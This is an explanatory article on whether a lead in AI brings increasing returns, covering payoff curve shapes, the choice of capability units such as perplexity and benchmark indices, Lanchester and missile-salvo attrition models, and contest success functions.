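# Increasing returns to a lead in AI: how the military and economic payoffs of technological superiority are modelled

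## What it means for a lead in AI to have increasing returns

A lead in artificial intelligence (AI) has increasing returns when each further step ahead of a rival brings a larger gain than the step before it. The rivals may be countries that fear each other's armies or companies that sell to the same customers. Whether returns increase affects how hard they should race. The leader has good reason to keep racing if the sixth month of a lead is worth more than the fifth, but gives up little by slowing down if it is worth less.

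Its best-known form concerns military power. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other superiority sufficient for complete world domination. Ten years later Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in *Situational Awareness* that a lead of "a year or two or three" on superintelligence (AI much smarter than the best human scientists) could decide a war as thoroughly as American technology decided the Gulf War. In his account, billions of automated scientists would push military technology through decades of progress in a few years, so a side slightly ahead in AI would end up far ahead in weapons. If AI systems improve fast enough, he thinks a lead of "mere months" could be enough, and he expects the winner to be able to destroy even an opponent's nuclear forces. Dario Amodei,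 the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote more mildly in *Machines of Loving Grace* that he wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, treats these as one claim under different names, then splits it in two. Perhaps some possible AI would give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage, but Mateusz doubts the much stronger claim that the United States can build that AI soon enough to justify the investment. The United States was stronger than its opponents by every measure in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and failed in all three. Industrial nations have failed to establish contact with the few dozen or few hundred inhabitants of North Sentinel Island, who have stone-age tools. Nobody knows the limits of AI that improves itself.

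The island is a poor example because outsiders have almost nothing to gain there, as Mateusz partly concedes. His wars are better evidence, but they show only that superior force failed to produce the government Washington wanted. Aschenbrenner's example is of one army destroying another. Both can be right, because they describe different stages in turning better technology into a better world for its owner.

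### The shapes a payoff can take

The capability lead $L$ is how far one side's AI is ahead of the other's, in some unit, with $L = 0$ at parity. The payoff function $V(L)$ is the leader's gain from a lead of size $L$. The marginal return is what one more unit of lead adds, $V(L+1) - V(L)$, or the slope $V'(L)$ if the lead varies smoothly.

A payoff is convex where marginal returns increase ($V'' > 0$) and concave where they diminish ($V'' < 0$). An S-shaped payoff is convex up to an inflection point and concave after it. A step payoff is zero below a threshold and takes its full value above it. The invented numbers below illustrate all four shapes, with the marginal return in brackets.

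| Lead | Convex | Concave | S-shaped | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 (+4) | 36 (+36) | 10 (+10) | 0 (+0) |
| 2 | 16 (+12) | 64 (+28) | 30 (+20) | 0 (+0) |
| 3 | 36 (+20) | 84 (+20) | 70 (+40) | 100 (+100) |
| 4 | 64 (+28) | 96 (+12) | 90 (+20) | 100 (+0) |
| 5 | 100 (+36) | 100 (+4) | 100 (+10) | 100 (+0) |

Every column starts at 0 and ends at 100, so someone who knew only that a lead of five units brings total victory could not tell which column applied. Anyone who argues from a single lopsided war has roughly the same problem, because the war supplies only one point on the curve and it takes at least three to show a bend.

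Bostrom's definition implies that the payoff to a lead must flatten at the top, because an advantage "sufficient" for world domination is a threshold and there is nothing to win beyond complete domination. The payoff curve can be a step or an S, but it cannot be convex throughout, and any increasing returns must lie below the threshold.

Nobody knows where that threshold is, so for a government that believes in it, the expected payoff rises gradually rather than in a single step. Suppose the payoff is a step worth 100, and the threshold is equally likely to be at one, two, three, four or five units. The expected payoff at those five points is then 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, which means returns are constant. If the government instead thinks the threshold is probably near three, the expected payoff follows an S-curve.

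Something like this may lie behind what Zilan Qian heard in Washington, as she describes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. She asked people who wanted a bigger American lead over China how far ahead would be far enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and she inferred from the policies on offer that the implicit one was "the larger, the better". Amodei has likewise written that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible". But "larger is better" is true of every column in the table, at least up to the threshold. It requires only that the payoff rises with the lead, which can happen even if each further step adds less than the last.

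### Steep is different from increasing

A lead in AI has increasing returns when the second 1% of lead matters more than the first, which means that the slope of the payoff, $V'$, rises as the lead grows ($V'' > 0$). People often confuse this with the claim that the payoff is steep, meaning that a 1% lead matters a lot ($V'$ is large).

A steep payoff need not have increasing returns. If a 1% lead lifts the chance of winning from 50% to 60%, and a second 1% lifts it to 65%, the payoff is very steep but its returns diminish from the start. In the table, the first unit of lead adds nine times as much in the concave column as in the convex one. A payoff can also be convex and almost flat, if the first unit adds a thousandth of a point and the second adds two thousandths.

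Returns can also be more than proportional without marginal returns increasing. A firm that earns 10 on each unit it sells and pays fixed costs of 5 makes a profit of 5 on one unit and 6 on 1.1 units. Its profit rises by 20% when its sales rise by 10%, even though each extra unit still adds 10.

Advocates of racing mostly write about how steeply the payoff rises with a lead. When Aschenbrenner says that every month of lead will matter, or that months could be decisive, he describes a high slope or a nearby threshold. He does not argue that the sixth month is worth more than the fifth, and if five months were already decisive, the sixth would be worth nothing.

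### From capability to value

A lead in AI is worth something only at the end of a chain:

capability lead → effectiveness in battle or production → outcome → value of that outcome

The outcome might be a war won or a share of a market, and its value is what the winner gains from it. Models of competition usually cover only some of the steps from a lead to its payoff and assume the rest. Returns can increase or diminish at any of these steps.

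More capable technology makes an organisation more effective only if the organisation puts it to use. Many of the national security leaders interviewed for *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), saw adoption as the deciding factor. More capable AI adds little to an army that cannot absorb it. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared such an army to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. There are signs that the companies that build AI face a similar problem. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares the length of the tasks that AI completes in OpenAI's daily work with the length implied by benchmark trends. From June to October 2026, the length in daily work grew far more slowly. This is evidence of a gap between test scores and usefulness at one company over a few months, but it is weaker evidence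 about the shape of the whole curve.

A link can also contain a step. Pruet and colleagues' example is planning depth, the number of decisions ahead that a planner can reliably evaluate. Many operations contain traps, which are moves that look attractive until the planner follows their consequences far enough. A planner who sees eight decisions ahead avoids a trap that closes at seven but not one that closes at nine. A side that plans deeper therefore gains nothing until it can see a trap that its opponent cannot, and then it gains a new option all at once. The payoff is a step if there is a single trap, but many traps of different depths would produce a series of steps that together approximate a slope.

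Mateusz's doubts concern the final link, from outcome to value. He imagines a United States strong enough to win a war against China and all its partners, but only with sizable losses, or one with a better bargaining position that still has to compromise. The chance of winning may have risen sharply without much change in the value of winning.

Because the links multiply, a bend at one of them does not fix the shape of the whole. Suppose effectiveness grows with the square root of capability, the outcome with the square of effectiveness, and value in proportion to the outcome. The exponents multiply to ½ × 2 × 1 = 1, so the payoff is a straight line even though one link is strongly convex. Replace the square with a cube and the total exponent is 1.5, which makes the payoff convex. For two smooth links, with effectiveness $g$ as a function of the lead and outcome $f$ as a function of effectiveness,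 the curvature of the combination is

$$(f \circ g)'' = f'' \cdot (g')^2 + f' \cdot g''.$$

Even if the outcome curve is convex, a concave effectiveness curve can make the overall returns to AI diminish, depending on how steep each curve is. Showing increasing returns in battle is therefore not enough to show increasing returns to AI.

### The answer depends on the unit

An earlier link runs from resources to capability. Pruet and colleagues distinguish a world in which AI improves gently as resources grow from one in which it improves abruptly. They ask whether a nation with ten times its adversary's computing power would make discoveries decisively faster. But whether improvement looks gentle or abrupt depends on what it is plotted against.

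A payoff can be convex in the logarithm of computing power but concave in computing power itself. Suppose the payoff doubles every time computing power rises tenfold, so that at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 times some baseline it is 1, 2, 4 and 8. Each tenfold rise adds more than the one before (1, then 2, then 4), so the payoff is convex in the logarithm. But the first 9 extra units of computing power add 1, or 0.11 each, while the next 90 add 2, or 0.022 each, and the next 900 add 4, or 0.0044 each. Each unit adds less as computing power grows, so the payoff is concave in computing power. In general, a rising payoff $V(C)$ has both properties whenever $-C\,V''(C)/V'(C)$ lies between 0 and 1. In this example it is about 0.7.

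Both plots are valid. A logarithmic scale suits the technology because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the computing power that the last one took, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out. Whoever pays for the chips has reason to use a linear scale, since their spending depends on how many they buy. A researcher and a finance minister could therefore agree on the data and still disagree about whether returns increase.

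In general, rescaling the axis can turn a convex payoff into a concave one, even when every system stays in the same order. If the payoff has a step, the jump remains after rescaling and only the threshold's value changes, so claims about thresholds are more robust than claims about curvature.

Returns to a lead can be called increasing only if the lead is measured on a scale where equal intervals mean equal amounts of something. Test scores are a poor scale for this. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test for language models, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answered every question correctly would score near 93%. Progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1 looks like stagnation mostly because the test left little room for improvement. If usefulness were plotted against these scores,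 even a steady rise would look explosive near the ceiling.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, solves the ceiling problem by combining many tests into a single scale of capability. Epoch AI finds that the frontier rises by about 0.6 units a year on that kind of scale, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. However, the spacing of the scale still comes from the statistical model. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares Epoch's index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not the same increment as going from 85 to 100. Elo ratings, which come from chess, have a firmer meaning, because a given difference in rating corresponds to a given chance of winning. But if someone's chance of outscoring a rival in mathematics rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%, the two equal gains in rating are not equal gains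 in mathematical ability.

### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026 the leading AI companies argued about this problem in public, because they wanted to limit capability and needed a number to limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text that it has not seen. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and lower is better. Researchers usually track its logarithm, also called the loss:

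$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{earlier tokens}).$$

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for evolving limits on how far AI may exceed people. It describes perplexity as "our closest approximation of model IQ", for use alongside other evaluations.

Perplexity is attractive as a unit because it does not saturate the way tests do, and one number tracks a wide range of abilities. On OpenAI's data, GPT-3.5 had a value of about 0.99 and could hold a conversation, while GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason productively in steps. Pachocki dates the arrival of transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics to values below 0.8. The mathematical breakthroughs began with a model at about 0.76, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, and he expects new abilities between 0.68 and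 0.70 but does not know what they will be. If so, ability arrives in jumps as loss falls smoothly, and no one can predict from the loss where the next jump will come. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which values.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disagreed with using loss as the unit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he calls it an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Companies measure loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it doesn't reflect what the model later learns through reinforcement learning, which trains it to solve problems and carry out tasks. Kaplan compared the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on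 Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch's index. Faisal (2026) gives the numbers in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses between 0.902 and 0.904 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149, respectively. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss of 0.876 but scored only 137.

GPT-4.5 was ahead of o3 when measured by loss, but 12 points behind it on the index. Because the two measures rank the models in opposite orders, and don't just space them differently, stretching one scale can't turn it into the other.

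Comparisons between companies are harder still, since each computes loss on its own data. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), lists 0.237 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.761 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, but their ratio is meaningless. The index puts both models on one scale, at 179.4 and 176.4, but Anthropic tested its own model in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one. A shared test set would fix part of this. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could make one fairly easily, and they support a limit on perplexity despite its faults. They also point out that a company could easily game the limit, since a very capable model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity.

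Even within one company, a percentage lead in loss has no fixed meaning, because text is partly unpredictable and nobody knows how low the loss can go. Pachocki lists this unknown floor among the measure's weaknesses. An unreleased OpenAI model reached a loss of 0.732, against 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Measured from zero, that is a 3.8% improvement. If the floor were 0.6, the new model would have closed 18% of the gap between Astra and the floor. A "5% lead in AI" is therefore meaningful only when the scale and its zero point are specified.

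Policymakers tend to measure a lead in months, as when ChinaTalk puts China six to seven months behind. Months are easy to count, and zero means parity, but the amount of progress made in a month varies over time. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A gap of 0.022 that used to amount to a year's lead therefore now amounts to about seven weeks.

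## Attrition models: how an edge in quality or numbers changes a battle

Attrition models are equations for how fast two forces destroy each other. They model how effectiveness in battle affects the outcome, which is one step in working out the value of a lead in AI. Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, and M. Osipov in Russia independently worked out the basic equations during the First World War. A century later, the US Army still based many of its combat simulations on variants of them.

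### Aimed fire and the square law

Suppose Blue has $B$ units and Red has $R$, and every unit can see an enemy and shoot at it. Each Blue unit destroys $b$ Red units an hour, and each Red unit destroys $r$ Blue units an hour. These two rates measure quality. Better guns or targeting software raise a side's own rate, while better armour lowers the enemy's. Each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it, which gives the aimed-fire equations, as in *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021):

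$$\frac{dR}{dt} = -bB, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -rR.$$

Dividing the second equation by the first removes time:

$$\frac{dB}{dR} = \frac{rR}{bB}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad bB\,dB = rR\,dR.$$

Integrating both sides, and doubling to clear the halves, gives

$$bB^2 - rR^2 = \text{constant}.$$

If the constant is positive, Red runs out of units while Blue still has some, so Blue wins whenever $bB^2 > rR^2$. This is the Lanchester square law, under which a force's strength is its quality per unit times the square of its numbers.

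A larger force has a double advantage because it does more damage and takes longer to wear down. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) points out that a force must be more than four times as effective to hold off an army twice its size. At exactly four times, both armies shrink towards zero and neither wins.

If AI raises both the quality and the number of a side's units by 10%, strength rises by 33%, since $1.1 \times 1.1^2 = 1.331$. Raising both by 20% increases strength by 73%, and raising both by 30% increases it by 120%. Each additional 10 points therefore adds more strength than the last (33, 40 and then 47 points), so returns to an edge in both are increasing, while returns to an edge in quality alone are constant.

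### Unaimed fire and the linear law

Gunners who shell a wood without seeing who is in it hit more when the wood is crowded. Their kills depend on the number of targets as well as the number of guns:

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = -bBR, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -rRB.$$

Dividing now gives $dB/dR = r/b$, so $bB - rR$ stays constant. Under this linear law, strength is quality times numbers. A larger force still fires more shells, but it also gives the enemy more to hit, which cancels one of the two advantages of numbers. A 10% increase in both quality and numbers raises strength by 21%.

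Hand-to-hand combat follows a linear law for a different reason, because only the men at the front can fight at any given time. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) therefore assigns the linear laws to ancient weapons and modern indirect fire, and the square law to direct fire.

A side has some control over which law it fights under. *Lanchester combat models* gives the example of a tank force that shoots with aimed fire from dispersed and disguised positions, so that the enemy can only fire back blindly. The benefit can be large. Suppose each side has 100 units and they start by destroying each other at the same rate, but only Red can aim. Blue's fire becomes less effective as Red thins out, while Red's does not. The equations become

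$$\frac{dB}{dt} = -rR, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = -\frac{r}{100}BR,$$

and $B^2/200 - R$ stays constant. It starts at $50 - 100 = -50$, so Red still has 50 units when Blue has none. To fight Red to a draw, Blue would need twice the rate of fire or about 141 units. AI that finds hidden targets could therefore be worth as much as a doubling of firepower, without improving a single gun.

### From strength to survivors

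Strength determines who wins, but a commander also cares about what is left afterwards. Setting $R = 0$ in the square law gives the number of Blue survivors. With 100 units on each side and a quality ratio of $q = b/r$, it is

$$B_{\text{end}} = 100\sqrt{1 - \frac{1}{q}}.$$

The loss ratio, enemy losses divided by own losses, is $q + \sqrt{q^2 - q}$ under aimed fire and $q$ under unaimed fire.

| Quality edge | Survivors, aimed fire | Loss ratio, aimed fire | Survivors, unaimed fire | Loss ratio, unaimed fire |
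|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 10 | 1.11 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 10% | 30 | 1.43 | 9 | 1.10 |
| 20% | 41 | 1.69 | 17 | 1.20 |
| 100% | 71 | 3.41 | 50 | 2.00 |

Under aimed fire, the first 1% advantage in quality saves 10 units. The next nine percentage points save about 2.2 units each, the ten after that about 1.1 each, and the last eighty less than 0.4 each. Returns to quality therefore diminish beyond parity. The payoff is extremely steep at parity, where the winner changes, and flattens as the edge grows. The loss ratio is also concave in quality, although for large edges it approaches a straight line that rises by 2 for each unit of $q$.

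An edge in numbers has much the same effect. If Blue has $n$ times as many units as Red and their quality is equal, the loss ratio is $n + \sqrt{n^2 - 1}$. This is also concave in $n$, even though the square law makes strength convex in numbers.

If Blue leads by a factor of $x$ in both quality and numbers, the loss ratio is $x^2 + \sqrt{x^4 - x}$. Leads of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% give ratios of 1.81, 2.37, 2.94, 3.52 and 4.14. Under the square law, returns to a lead in both diminish until the lead reaches about 18%, when Blue is already winning comfortably, and increase gently after that.

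The jump at parity comes partly from two unrealistic assumptions, the first of which is that chance plays no part. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* compares Lanchester's equations to Newton's second law and describes them as an example of mechanistic determinism. Under the square law, a side that is 1% stronger always wins, so the law is a limiting case of the contest success functions that give the weaker side some chance.

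The second assumption is that both sides fight to the last unit. Atkinson, Kress and MacKay point out that battles seldom go that far, because one force usually surrenders or withdraws once its losses pass a tolerable level. Suppose each side gives up after losing 30 of its 100 units. A quality edge of 1%, 10%, 20% or 100% then makes the loser's losses 1.01, 1.12, 1.24 or 2.19 times the winner's, so the ratio rises almost linearly with the edge. The winning side still switches when the edge crosses parity, but the winner's losses barely change there. Most of the losses that a slightly better army avoids in Lanchester's equations would come late in the battle, after a real opponent had already surrendered or withdrawn.

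Atkinson and colleagues name two other complications, both of which weaken the advantage of numbers. Soldiers waste fire on targets that are already dead, and terrain may let only a fraction of a force's units shoot at a time.

### Missile salvos

Warships with missiles don't wear each other down gradually. Wayne Hughes of the US Naval Postgraduate School published a model in 1995 for battles in which each fleet launches a salvo and shoots down what it can of the other's. Let Blue have $B$ ships that each fire $\alpha$ accurate missiles, and let Red have $R$ ships that each intercept $z$ missiles and sink after $w$ hits. Red then loses

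$$\Delta R = \frac{\alpha B - zR}{w}$$

ships, with a minimum of zero and a maximum of $R$. Blue's losses follow from the same formula with the roles reversed.

In a simple example, two fleets of ten ships fight each other. Each ship fires four accurate missiles, intercepts three and sinks after two hits. Each fleet therefore fires 40 missiles, of which the other intercepts 30, and the remaining ten sink five ships on each side. A second case gives one fleet, Blue, an edge in both offence and defence.

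| Edge | Missiles that hit Red | Missiles that hit Blue | Red ships sunk | Blue ships sunk | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 10% | 14 | 7 | 7 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 20% | 18 | 4 | 9 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 30% | 22 | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 20 |

At 30% the formula gives 11 Red ships sunk, but Red has only ten. The three steps add 1, 2.5 and 15.5 to the loss ratio, so returns increase sharply here. Lanchester's aimed-fire equations give loss ratios of only 1.7, 2.2 and 2.8 for the same edges in offence and defence.

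The difference arises because each side's losses depend on a small difference between two large numbers, the missiles fired at it and the missiles it stops. When ten of 40 missiles get through, stopping three more cuts the damage by 30%, but when only four get through, it cuts the damage by 75%. At an edge of one third, no missiles get through to the stronger side, so it loses nothing and the loss ratio is infinite.

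However, only the ratio shows increasing returns. Each extra 10% saves Blue another 1.5 ships and sinks another two of Red's until Red runs out, so returns measured in ships are constant and then fall. Which measure matters depends on what the fleet does next. A navy that expects to fight again next week benefits from having 9.5 ships rather than eight, but by less than the ratio's jump from 4.5 to 20 suggests.

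The increasing returns also depend on offence and defence being closely matched. If each ship could intercept only one missile instead of three, both fleets would sink completely at parity and would still do so if Blue had a 30% edge, so the payoff would be flat over that range. If each ship could intercept five, no missile would get through at parity, and the payoff would have a threshold, because Blue would sink nothing until its edge passed 25%. Fleets have seldom exchanged missile salvos in war, so there is little data to show which case is typical.

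In this model, numbers no longer count for more than quality. Eleven ordinary ships fighting ten produce the same first exchange as ten ships with 10% better offence and defence, because either fleet fires 10% more missiles and makes 10% more interceptions than ten ordinary ships would.

### Quality against cheap mass

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, by Burdette and six RAND colleagues (2026), examines whether AI would favour quantity or quality. Their historical example is the Me 262, a German jet fighter of the Second World War. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, they estimated that the jet was about nine times as lethal as the P-51D Mustang, an American propeller fighter. Under the square law, three Mustangs for every jet would have cancelled that edge, since $3^2 =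 9$.

On 10 April 1945, American bombers and their P-51 escorts shot down 30 of 50 Me 262 jets and lost ten bombers to them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *April 10 1945*. That fits the idea that numbers can beat quality, but it is a weak test because the jets were there to attack the bombers rather than to fight the P-51s.

ScienceBlog also describes an imagined battle in which 950 cheap drones beat 300 superb autonomous jets. The article says that the jets kill nine drones for each jet lost. If each jet is nine times as effective as a drone, the drones also win under the square law, but narrowly, because their strength is $950^2 = 902{,}500$ and the jets' is $9 \times 300^2 = 810{,}000$. About 304 drones survive, so the swarm loses 646 aircraft to destroy 300. In this model, the jets would kill nine drones for each loss only if the two sides had equal numbers. Against 950 drones,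 they start by killing about 2.8 for each loss.

Whether such a victory is worthwhile depends on what the aircraft cost. ScienceBlog reports RAND's estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter resembling the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. If that ratio applied to the imagined battle, the 950 drones would cost as much as 202 of the jets, a third less than the force they defeat. In general, cheap units win on an equal budget if the square of the cost ratio exceeds the quality ratio, so a cost ratio of 4.7 would overcome a quality edge of up to about 22 to 1.

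AI makes cheap units more attractive because an aircraft without a pilot needs no life support or flight training, and an air force can store it for years like a missile. The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme aims to field thousands of cheaper uncrewed aircraft, according to CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law*. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, uses both Lanchester's and Hughes's equations to explain why drones such as those in Ukraine favour large numbers. In *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues at RAND (2026) think large numbers of cheap unmanned systems could let the United States defeat a major power whose forces are larger. They still expect expensive systems to keep important roles, and they warn Washington not to count on an unassailable first-mover advantage, according to a summary reprinted by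 Homeland Security News Wire.

A leader whose AI improves only the quality of its units gets diminishing returns. The number of units an opponent needs to match the leader grows with the square root of the quality edge, so edges of 4, 9 and 16 to 1 require two, three and four times as many units.

The side with better technology could overcome a rival's greater numbers in two ways. The first is a much larger edge in quality. RAND's researchers treat 9 to 1 as probably about the best that any side can achieve against a sophisticated rival, but Aschenbrenner's scenario, in which AI compresses decades of military progress into a few years, implies a far higher ceiling. At 100 to 1, the weaker side would need ten times the numbers, and a cost ratio of 4.7 would no longer be enough. The second is to use AI to make cheap units as well as good ones. A country whose AI also ran its factories could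 lead in both quality and numbers.

The RAND study is less optimistic about AI that finds the enemy. It predicts that AI will improve sensing but also help the hiding side manage decoys, false radio traffic and movements timed to satellite blind spots. Combining data from many sensors into one picture is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. If deception keeps pace with sensing, forces will still often fire without knowing exactly where the enemy is, and the square law will fit their battles less well.

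### How well the equations fit real battles

The case for cheap mass depends heavily on the square law, for which the evidence is poor. J. H. Engel appeared to verify the law in 1954 with data from the Battle of Iwo Jima, and it became the default model for large modern battles. Stymfal (2022) thinks the law may work in some cases, especially where forces are concentrated, but found few attempts to test whether other equations fit the Iwo Jima data.

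Testing Lanchester's equations properly requires daily records of strength and losses on both sides, which are rare. Two good sets became available as databases, one in 1989 for the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45 and one in 1996 for the 1943 Battle of Kursk (Dinges, *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk*, 2001). Bracken's *Lanchester models of the Ardennes campaign* (1995) combined tanks, artillery and other forces into a single measure of strength and fitted four versions of the equations to the Ardennes data. Fricker's *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) extended the analysis to the entire campaign, added air sorties, and concluded that neither the linear nor the square law fits.

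Fricker's data fit a third rule better, the logarithmic law, under which a side's losses depend on its own numbers and not on the enemy's. If that is right, a side that sends more units into battle can lose more of them before it runs out, but it doesn't destroy the enemy any faster.

The square law also fits the Kursk data poorly. The usual measure of fit is $R^2$, the share of the variation in losses that an equation accounts for, where 1 is perfect. When Lucas and Dinges counted only the forces fighting on each day, $R^2$ was 0.62 for the linear law, 0.54 for the logarithmic law and 0.29 for the square law. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) searched for the best parameters for both battles. For the Ardennes, $R^2$ reached only about 0.3, and the laws fit about equally well. The Dupuy Institute's *The Use of the Two Campaign Data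 Bases* (2019) sums up the tests against both databases with "They failed."

Other researchers have tried to make the equations fit better by adding to them. *Fitting Lanchester's square law to the Ardennes Campaign* (Hung, Yang and colleagues, 2005) introduces a tactical factor and a shift in time. *Fitting Heterogeneous Lanchester Models on the Kursk Campaign* (2019) attributes tank losses to artillery as well as to enemy tanks, which is more realistic. But extra terms nearly always improve the fit to existing data, and a law that needs different corrections for each campaign is not much use for predicting the next one.

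These tests are weaker evidence against the square law than they seem. Campaign data combine hundreds of separate fights, so the law could hold in a single tank duel without showing up in an army's totals. Total strength may also change too little from day to day to show whether losses depend on numbers or their square. *The effect of battle circumstances on fitting Lanchester equations to the Battle of Kursk* (2004) attributes the lack of consensus to a shortage of detailed data.

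RAND's example concerns aircraft, though, and the evidence on air combat is more direct. In the Royal Air Force's *Air Power Review*, Horwood, MacKay and Price examined several historical air campaigns and found that air combat doesn't obey a tactical square law. Losses depended instead on which side was attacking.

The choice between quality and mass depends heavily on the exponent. Suppose strength is quality times numbers to the power $p$, with $p = 2$ for the square law and $p = 1$ for the linear law. Offsetting a 9 to 1 edge in quality then takes $9^{1/p}$ times the numbers, which is 3 under the square law, 4.3 if $p = 1.5$ and 9 under the linear law. Since a jet costs 4.7 times as much as a drone, an equal budget buys enough drones to offset the jets' quality only if $p$ is above about 1.4. Below that, the jets are the better choice on RAND's own figures.

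## Contest success functions: from relative strength to the chance of winning

A contest success function turns two sides' strengths into each side's chance of winning. It allows for the fact that the weaker side in a real war sometimes wins through luck, weather or an enemy's mistake, whereas in Lanchester's equations a side that is 1% stronger always wins. Economists first used such functions to study lobbying, in which firms spend money to win a favour from the government, and then applied them to lawsuits, elections and wars.

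### The ratio form

The most common version comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. If the two sides have strengths $S_1$ and $S_2$, side 1 wins with probability

$$p_1 = \frac{S_1^m}{S_1^m + S_2^m}.$$

The exponent $m$, called the decisiveness parameter, sets how strongly a given ratio of strength affects the chance of winning. If $m$ is close to zero, each side's chance is close to 50 per cent, whatever their strengths. If $m = 1$, each side's chance equals its share of the total strength. The table gives the stronger side's chance of winning, in per cent.

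| Edge in strength | m = 1 | m = 5 | m = 10 | m = 20 | m = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1% | 50 | 51 | 52 | 55 | 62 |
| 10% | 52 | 62 | 72 | 87 | 99 |
| 20% | 55 | 71 | 86 | 97 | 100 |
| 30% | 57 | 79 | 93 | 99 | 100 |

At $m = 10$, a 10% lead adds 22 percentage points to the chance of winning, extending it to 20% adds another 14, and extending it to 30% adds another 7. Returns diminish for the side that is ahead in every other column too, and they diminish faster when the contest is more decisive. At $m = 50$, the first 10% of lead adds 49 points and the second adds less than one. So if a small lead in strength would be enough to settle a war, a large one would add little to the chance of winning.

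The side that is behind, by contrast, gains more from each step as it catches up. At $m = 10$, rising from 70% to 80% of the rival's strength adds 7 percentage points to its chance of winning, rising from 80% to 90% adds 16, and rising from 90% to equal strength adds 24.

Lanchester's square law can supply the strengths for this formula. A side that leads by a factor of $x$ in both quality and numbers has $x^3$ times its rival's strength, so with $m = 10/3$ its odds of winning are $x^{10}$ to 1 and the $m = 10$ column applies. As the lead in both grows from nothing to 10% and then to 20%, the side's strength relative to its rival's rises by 33 percentage points and then by another 40, but its chance of winning rises by 22 points and then by 14. In this case, converting strength into a chance of winning removes the increasing returns.

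### The logistic form

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two strengths:

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(S_2 - S_1)}}.$$

This is an S-shaped logistic curve. The parameter $k$ sets how sharply the chance of winning responds to the absolute difference in strength, as $m$ does for the ratio. Near parity, each extra unit of strength adds about $k/4$ to the chance of winning. If $k = 0.04$ and both sides have 100 units, ten more units raise a side's chance from 50% to about 60%.

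The two forms are closely related. Since $S^m = e^{m \ln S}$, the ratio form can also be written as

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{m(\ln S_2 - \ln S_1)}}.$$

Jia and Skaperdas (2011) point out in *Technologies of Conflict* that the ratio form is the logistic form with strength measured in logarithms. The two forms therefore differ only in the unit of strength, but this changes their predictions. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, gives the example of two fighters against one. Under the logistic form, the two have the same chance of winning as 1,001 fighters against 1,000, which seems to give the 1,001 far too high a chance. Under the ratio form, they have the same chance as 2,000 against 1,000, though a two-to-one advantage may well be more reliable in a large battle than in a brawl.

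Under the logistic form, the same percentage advantage is much more decisive in large battles than in small ones. With $k = 0.04$, 110 units beat 100 about 60% of the time, but 1,100 beat 1,000 about 98% of the time.

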